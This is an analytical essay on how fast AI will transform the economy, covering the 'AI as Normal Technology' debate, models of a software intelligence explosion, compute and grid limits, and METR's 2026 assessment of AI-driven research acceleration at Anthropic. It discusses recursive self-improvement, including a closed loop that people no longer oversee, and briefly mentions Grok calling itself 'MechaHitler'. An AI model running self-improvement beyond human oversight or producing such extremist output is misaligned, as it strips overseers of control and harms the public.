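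Comparing AI alone with people who use AI creates another problem. People who can consult an AI forecaster can always copy its answer, so the claim that they need never do worse than AI alone is trivially true. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A fairer test is whether people improve on the AI's forecast. The original prediction comes closer to this test because it allows people only simple tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses, such as misjudging one's own confidence.

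Alexander also argues that AI need not surpass the best humans to pose a grave challenge, because systems that matched them would work many times faster and companies could copy them at will. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed matters in few jobs, because most do not require long calculations or quick reactions. That seems right for judges and nurses but less so for research, where a thousand copies could each try a different approach at the same time if there were enough chips to run them.

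### Getting around slow institutions

Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace of AI's spread, so hospitals and courts are the wrong places to measure it. He notes that few hospitals were buying sophisticated prediction tools while, according to one study, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. He also points to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which went back online soon after calling itself "MechaHitler". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from relying on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey which found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither figure shows how often AI changed a decision.

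The fast view also depends on fewer adopters than the normal-technology view assumes. In Alexander's account, the most important are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The original essay explicitly leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Alexander objects that the military is central to arms races and depends on civilian AI. The omission is a gap, since a theory about cautious institutions should cover the institution with the most reason to adopt AI quickly.

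In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged another exception, which is that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but thought AI's dangers might justify restrictions on what companies release. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether an ability helps attackers or defenders more, and governments should strengthen defences throughout society. The slow adoption they describe makes this harder, because it affects many of the organisations that need better defences.

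"AI as Normal Technology" makes a prediction about persuasion that covers only acts against a person's own interests. Officials may benefit from dropping a wasteful procedure, so the prediction does not rule out Alexander's idea that superintelligence would talk bureaucracies into cutting red tape. Air traffic control is a better answer to Alexander, because the case for modernising it is already strong and a more eloquent advocate might not add much. But an AI that could also design the replacement, plan the transition and negotiate with everyone involved would offer more than eloquence.

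Other critics object to the historical comparison. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that industrialisation mainly mechanised manual and very repetitive tasks, whereas much of today's work is varied and intellectual. Earlier technologies also could not do research. Factory owners took about 40 years to learn how to arrange a factory around electric motors. An AI might help with such a problem by proposing a layout and testing it in simulation.

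Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect no sudden break. They also attribute the slow part of electrification to experimentation across many industries and to new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. AI could shorten the search for a good factory layout, but it would do less to speed up retraining and rebuilding. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the delay came from that search.

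### What would refute the thesis

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. This is consistent with their thesis, which is about what happens after a capability exists. It also means that most AI news cannot count as evidence against them. They say their thesis will seem almost tautological to anyone who shares their causal framework. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios are meaningful only within the rival worldview.

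They have some grounds for declining. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge these eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, and he has conceded the errors. But their claim that AI's social effects will be gradual is also a prediction, and it needs a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor say two events would count against their view: recursive self-improvement, and strong AGI within a decade. They do not specify how ambitious a form of recursive self-improvement would count. A modest form may have begun. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Narayanan reserves his concern for "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop that people no longer oversee. If only the full form counts, the evidence against their view would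 come late, when people no longer oversee the loop.

Strong AGI is also a late test. "AI as Normal Technology" defines it partly by its environment, so no system could meet the definition while still in a laboratory. By the time one did, the rapid change the paper considers unlikely would already be under way. The authors have also argued that people may not know whether somebody has built AGI, even afterwards.

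Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific claims, including their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, can be tested earlier. The original essay also predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. When they wrote it, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. If hospitals, banks or courts began handing such decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them, and kept doing so because the results were good, that would be strong evidence against the thesis well before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform real work. If AI reaches those capabilities, they expect their claims about outside barriers to face a much harder test.

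The thesis is also hard to refute because it is partly advice. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that many limits on AI's power are external and should be. Narayanan thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved as intended, and he wants policy to prevent it. If governments removed the safeguards and AI then spread quickly, the forecast would have been wrong even if the advice was good. A forecast has to allow for people ignoring good advice, especially when they fear that a rival will get ahead.

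### The path this model implies

On this view, AI methods could improve very quickly while the economy changes over decades, at different times in different sectors, with no single year dividing the old economy from the new one. Narayanan expects that people will have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now. According to Kapoor and colleagues, he and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. People would spend more of their time specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this shift, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

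"AI as Normal Technology" does not claim that progress would stop there. It compares the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when observers could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Alexander could not get a date from Narayanan and Kapoor, so he guessed from this comparison that they see the next stage as 50 to 100 years away.

The path also depends on people choosing to keep some of the limits. Narayanan sees the continuing need for human researchers as a safeguard, and thinks closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than how much computing power a company uses. Larsen and Dean, by contrast, would restrict computing power.

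## Computing power as a limit on AI research

A limit on computing power, or compute, would slow automated researchers only if they could not make up for it with more or better thinking. Today's researchers need a lot of compute because they can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for a better AI system will work. To test whether a new neural network design learns faster, for example, they have to train one network with the change and one without it, then compare the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as depending on each other, since researchers need chips to sort good ideas from bad ones and must also come up with useful experiments to run on them.

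*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three uses of compute, each of which could become a bottleneck: running experiments, training the next system, and inference, which means running existing systems, including any AI researchers. A company could have enough chips to run a million AI researchers but too few to test their ideas.

### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

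Researchers measure training compute by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a system. The system's performance depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Algorithmic progress means that algorithms need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company triples its training compute and its new algorithms need only a quarter as many operations for the same result, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

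Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, though it could be anywhere from five to 14 months. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth each year, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The compute used to train the largest systems has also grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so at those rates effective compute, the product of training compute and efficiency, grows about sixteenfold a year.

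These figures leave out new abilities, and Kokotajlo and Lifland objected to Davidson's earlier estimate for the same reason. It may also be wrong to call all of the gains "algorithmic". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of them might come from better training data.

### What happens above and below the line

Eth and Davidson ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. It would need no new factories or power stations, so it could happen much faster than one that needed them. Two conditions have to hold for it to happen, and the first concerns how quickly good ideas run out.

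In the simplest example, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so the next takes six and the one after that 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing even though the number of researchers keeps rising. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1 month and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point the example gives infinite progress.

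The general version uses *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total stock of research doubles, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. To double the software once, the stock has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the one before. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

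times as long as the last. The line between fizzling and exploding is at *r* = 1, where a doubling of research yields exactly one doubling of software. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that compute never limits the work.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 5.5 | 2 in the second year |
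| 0.9 | 8% longer | 8.7 | 5.2 in the second year |
| 1 | Same length | 12 | 12 in the second year |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 21 | Infinite after about 16 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Infinite after less than 3 months | |

At first, people watching from outside might not be able to tell whether *r* is just above or just below the line, because after six months software has doubled about five times if *r* is 0.9 and about seven times if it is 1.1. Progress below the line can also be fast. Eth and Davidson estimate that even at 0.7, the first year would bring a gain of roughly the same order as a year of progress in 2025, which came from better chips and higher spending as well as better software.

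Software improvements can only get so much out of a fixed set of chips, and *r* has to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson think the limit is far away. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, about a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in early 2025. This is evidence that AI systems could learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to find the algorithms.

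Epoch AI has estimated *r* in several fields by comparing efficiency gains with growth in research. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for learning by trial and error in video games, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards because they think improvements made after training could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities plausibly by another factor of two. Their best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4.

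The direction of the adjustments is reasonable, but their size is a matter of judgement. The underlying data are also thin. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which ignores how good the researchers were. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for values above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models do not fit the process well.

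### Can labour replace compute?

The second condition is that extra labour can substitute for extra compute. An AI company would soon have plenty of labour, because Eth and Davidson calculate that the chips that trained a leading system in early 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Whether those copies could achieve much without more experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

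A standard formula turns this into a forecast. With equal weights on compute *K* and labour *L*, research effort is

$$F=\left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* times *L*, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute does not.

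| How easily labour replaces compute | σ | Gain from 10 times the labour | Gain from 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Easily | 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and anyone hired beyond the number it can support has nothing to do. At any value below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise research output only up to a ceiling, much as in Amdahl's law. At 0.5, output can at most double. At 1 and above, there is no ceiling. After a tenfold increase in labour, output differs only modestly between 0.5, 1 and values above 1. After a thousandfold increase, which automation could bring, it can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

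Many forecasters use something close to the Cobb-Douglas form. Tadepalli uses a version from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, so ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress. With equal weights, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up in software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this relation to estimate labour uplift from measured progress.

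Whitfill and Wu (2025) combine the two conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, so an explosion requires only that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could cause an explosion without any automation.

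In the Cobb-Douglas case, their condition requires *r* multiplied by labour's weight to exceed 1. This means *r* must be above 2 with equal weights, or above about 1.8 with Greenblatt's weights. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 includes values above and below both thresholds. So even moderate dependence on compute makes the returns estimates support the fast view much less than they first appear to.

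The estimates of *r* may also be too high. Compute was growing throughout the period that Epoch AI studied, so some of the progress that its method attributes to researchers may have come from their having more chips. If the number of researchers doubled while compute quadrupled, research effort in the equal-weights case would have grown 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. An apparent *r* of 1.4 would then really be about 0.9. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that holding hardware constant may reduce *r* significantly.

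Some models of AI progress do not include limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks at how AI takes over research tasks from people as it improves, but states that it does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore apply only if there is enough compute.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

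Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time, and they measured how much the companies shifted from staff to compute in response.

The companies shifted a great deal between labour and compute, and the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, was 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes and a software explosion is plausible.

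The second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers need larger experiments to learn about the best systems as those systems grow. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at close to full size. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift towards labour. The resulting estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

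Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This forces the number of full-size experiments to be constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but these two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

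They also point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. This is weak evidence that experiments have to grow along with the systems, because it rests on only 27 observations and one guessed ratio.

### Getting more from each experiment

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to make progress despite a shortage of compute. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers could stop a run as soon as the result is clear and analyse the data more thoroughly. They could also work on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions for an existing model or better software around it.

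The first of these works only if experiments of the old size remain informative. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for an experiment and for a full training run in the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments does not change. Eth and Davidson similarly concede in a footnote that if the best system were many generations beyond GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, tests on a system of GPT-3's size might reveal little about it.

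How much researchers can learn from small experiments is therefore very important, and there is good evidence that they can learn a lot. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But this ability already contributes to today's rate of progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small runs makes every experiment more valuable without removing the ceiling. To escape the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones as their numbers grew. The fast view's claim that AI can greatly improve the choice of experiments is largely a claim that they can keep improving in this way.

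### A large speed-up without an explosion

Greenblatt argues that full automation would probably speed up AI progress greatly even if the conditions for an explosion were not met. Part of the gain would come in a single jump when AI labour first becomes abundant. With his weights, a hundredfold rise in labour initially makes software progress almost 13 times faster, before ideas become harder to find.

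The feedback loop speeds up software progress even when it is too weak to keep accelerating. Suppose *r* times labour's weight is 0.5, half the value required for an explosion. A 1% improvement in software adds 1% to AI labour, which leads to a further improvement of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the total reaches 2%. If the product is 0.9 instead, the total reaches 10%. As long as companies keep adding chips, each addition starts the process again, and software improves twice as fast as it would without the loop, or ten times as fast if the product is 0.9.

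Greenblatt's estimates imply two to two and a half years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. That is much slower than in *AI 2027*, but it would still be the fastest year in the field's history. He cautions that AI will have helped with research for some time by then, so it will already have found many of the easier improvements. He adds that compute may be growing more slowly than now, in which case the speedup would multiply a slower starting pace.

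### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Another objection is that some improvements help mainly large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes these from changes that help at any size, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. Layer normalisation sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, did little for small models but became crucial for large ones. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes like multi-query attention, which became more valuable as companies trained bigger systems.

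If so, past progress overstates what software could achieve on fixed chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word. In the example, the design saves about a tenth of the compute in a small training run and three quarters in a run a hundred thousand times as large. Someone measuring the saving after years of growth in compute would credit the design with a fourfold gain. During a software explosion, compute would not grow, so the gain would stay small.

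Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is minor, because AI companies probably compare each new system with one from a few months or a year earlier, which used only a little less computing power to train. In his example, a company trains one system in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new system, so the usual method gives an efficiency gain of 3.3. It would be fairer to test the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the true gain is 2.5.

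Whether this is minor depends on how close *r* is to the line. The gains compound, so the relevant measure is the growth rate, which falls by about a quarter when 3.3 becomes 2.5. An *r* of 3 would fall to about 2.3, which changes little. An *r* of 1.2, to which Davidson had earlier lowered his own estimate, would fall to about 0.9, below the line. The numbers are illustrative, and he asks companies to publish the real ones.

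His answer addresses a bias in measurement, but it does less to prevent missed discoveries. A team restricted to small experiments might test an idea that works only at large scale, see no benefit and drop it. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, discussed this problem in a podcast episode, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a breakthrough that helps only at large scale. However, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms can support a case for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

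### Chips, power and local opposition

A software explosion would by definition run on chips that companies already had. The supply of new chips matters more for how soon AI can automate research and how fast progress would be if the loop fell short of an explosion.

The supply of computing power is growing, but probably more slowly than the fourfold annual growth once seen in the largest training runs. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, a report by Asianet Newsable, says growth is held back by slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern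 Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. Chips also become more efficient, and if the work they do per unit of electricity doubled every two years, total computing power across all data centres would grow roughly 1.6-fold a year. A leading AI company can grow faster by taking a larger share of that computing power, but not indefinitely.

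Local politics adds to the delay. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, opponents object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A company that loses a vote can build somewhere else, so the votes are more likely to delay the industry and raise its costs than to stop it. They are still an external bottleneck, since a better AI design does not connect a site to the grid or win local approval.

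However, designs that need less compute can make the bottleneck matter less, and Anthropic has recently provided evidence of this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

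Anthropic had earlier expected larger models than this figure suggests. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who said Anthropic had told them that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below that mark. backslashN (2026) adds that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply in the same discussion points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

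According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much, which favours the fast view. Anthropic now wants regulators to lower the threshold for their rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ training operations, because the higher threshold misses some capable models.

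But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if much of the compute went into the experiments that found the better algorithms. His figures are good evidence that the size of the final training run did not limit Anthropic in 2026, but they don't show how much the company would have achieved with fewer experiments. They also cast doubt on the fixed ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. If research compute grows while training runs stay about the same size, a company can run more full-size experiments every year, and the ceiling rises even without AI labour.

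A policy that applies only to very large training runs could therefore miss most of the activity. The disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would also cover experiments and the AI agents that launch them, and could appear every two weeks.

### What would settle the question

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the key question to be whether AI's self-improvement would accelerate with compute held fixed. An AI company could test part of this directly by giving several teams the same compute budget, randomly assigning them different amounts of AI labour, and measuring how much each team improves training efficiency at a fixed scale. With ten times the labour, the equal-weights model predicts about 3.2 times as much research effort, while a model in which labour cannot substitute for compute predicts no gain. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

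Such a trial would have to be long and use large differences in labour. In the first weeks, a team with more help might fix bugs and stop wasteful runs, which would make labour look like a good substitute for compute until those savings ran out. A second trial that varied compute and held labour constant would show whether experiments are worth as much as Kaplan suggests. To answer the objection about scale, the company would also need to test the winning algorithms in both small and large training runs.

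Outsiders can't do most of this, because the data and the chips belong to the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI performs. If other companies reported the same measurements for several years, researchers could replace Whitfill and Wu's single ratio with real figures. Slow grid connections may provide another test by limiting compute growth. If that growth falls well below its old rate while AI labour keeps expanding, and algorithms still improve as fast as before at a fixed scale, that would be strong evidence that labour can replace compute. Researchers would first have to check that companies had not moved chips from serving customers to running experiments.

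## AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the internal data that could show whether automated research is speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This finding led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own.

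### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

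METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is of little use over several years, because it soon goes from too hard to too easy. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), explained how it built a comparable index for mathematics. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

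$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The scale has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means that scores rise by twice as many points a year, which need not make the models twice as useful.

In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier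 models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result also depends on when the faster period began. In April 2026, Anthropic had scores for fewer models. From those scores, it calculated that its pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if the change came with its model Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) if it came with Opus 4.6.

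Later models have narrowed the possible explanations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump from Anthropic's new Mythos models, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models that METR added do not fit that explanation, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A mixture of a jump and a faster pace is still possible, since dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well.

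Most of the METR team settled on a doubling, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team also relied on evidence other than the index. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, saying it could help other developers speed up.

The redactions matter most for the finding on bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important result for the fast view. But METR could not describe the details it saw of the bottlenecks, the estimates of algorithmic progress or the forecasts for future models, so readers have to trust its judgement on the point that the two sides dispute.

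### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the baseline of 1 gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used.

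Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Its scores on the public index then began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI coding agents for this, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, at a different time, so Anthropic may have just been late to benefit from the same change in training.

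Epoch AI's analysis from April 2026 fits this account. On three of its four capability measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. All three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and this kind of training works best. The fourth, which gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration.

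The rival explanation is a serious one for late 2025, and METR partly accepts it, saying that other factors played a large role in that period. It is harder to judge for October 2026 because METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are redacted. Both explanations can be true, since reasoning models made coding agents good enough to help with research.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold labour uplift

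If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the researchers' speedup in three steps.

The first step is to separate progress in algorithms from growth in computing power. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grew sixteenfold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 256-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. If training compute still grows fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 64-fold, which is three times as many doublings a year as before. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to estimate that algorithms would improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but she widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

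The second step allows for experiments. Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, and squaring the 2 to 3 gives an uplift of between 4 and 9. If *S* is the overall speed-up, *c* the old growth rate of training compute divided by that of algorithms, and *w* the weight on labour, the first two steps amount to

$$\text{labour uplift}=\bigl(S+(S-1)\,c\bigr)^{1/w}$$

The next table assumes that compute and algorithms previously grew at the same rate. Its last column uses the formula for a case in which labour is a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5, with equal weights).

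| Overall speed-up from AI | How many times faster algorithms improve | Uplift, equal weights | Uplift, labour weighted 0.55 | Uplift, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 4.9 | Impossible |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7.4 | Impossible |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 19 | Impossible |

The uplift is very sensitive to the assumed speed-up. Replacing 2 with 1.4, METR's estimate from all developers' models, cuts the uplift from 9 to about 3. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have been the main source of recent progress suggests that *c* is less than 1. If algorithms used to improve twice as fast as training compute grew, the uplift for a doubling is 6 instead of 9. If Anthropic had twice as many chips for experiments as its old trend implied, the uplift halves, because the extra chips account for part of the speed-up. If labour's weight were only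 0.3, the uplift would instead have to be 39.

In the third step, Cotra accounts for good ideas running out sooner when research speeds up. After some months at the new pace, researchers have used up the easier improvements, so they need more labour to keep up that pace. She raises the estimate to perhaps 10 and stresses that this is very uncertain.

A rough calculation suggests that this step can as much as double the labour requirement. If algorithms improve three times as fast as their usual fourfold a year, after three months they are twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If *r*, the measure of returns to research, is 2, the next improvements take about 1.4 times as much research effort. Squaring that raises the labour requirement from 9 to 18. With *r* at 4, the value Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer, it rises only to about 13. At the low end, where algorithms improve twice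 as fast, the requirement rises from 4 to between 5 and 6. Cotra's 10 falls within this range, but the range is wide, from about 5 to 18.

She compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp that gives every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This is worth much more than nine extra colleagues, since a team of ten rarely does ten times the valuable work of one person. She finds her estimate surprisingly close to one from Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

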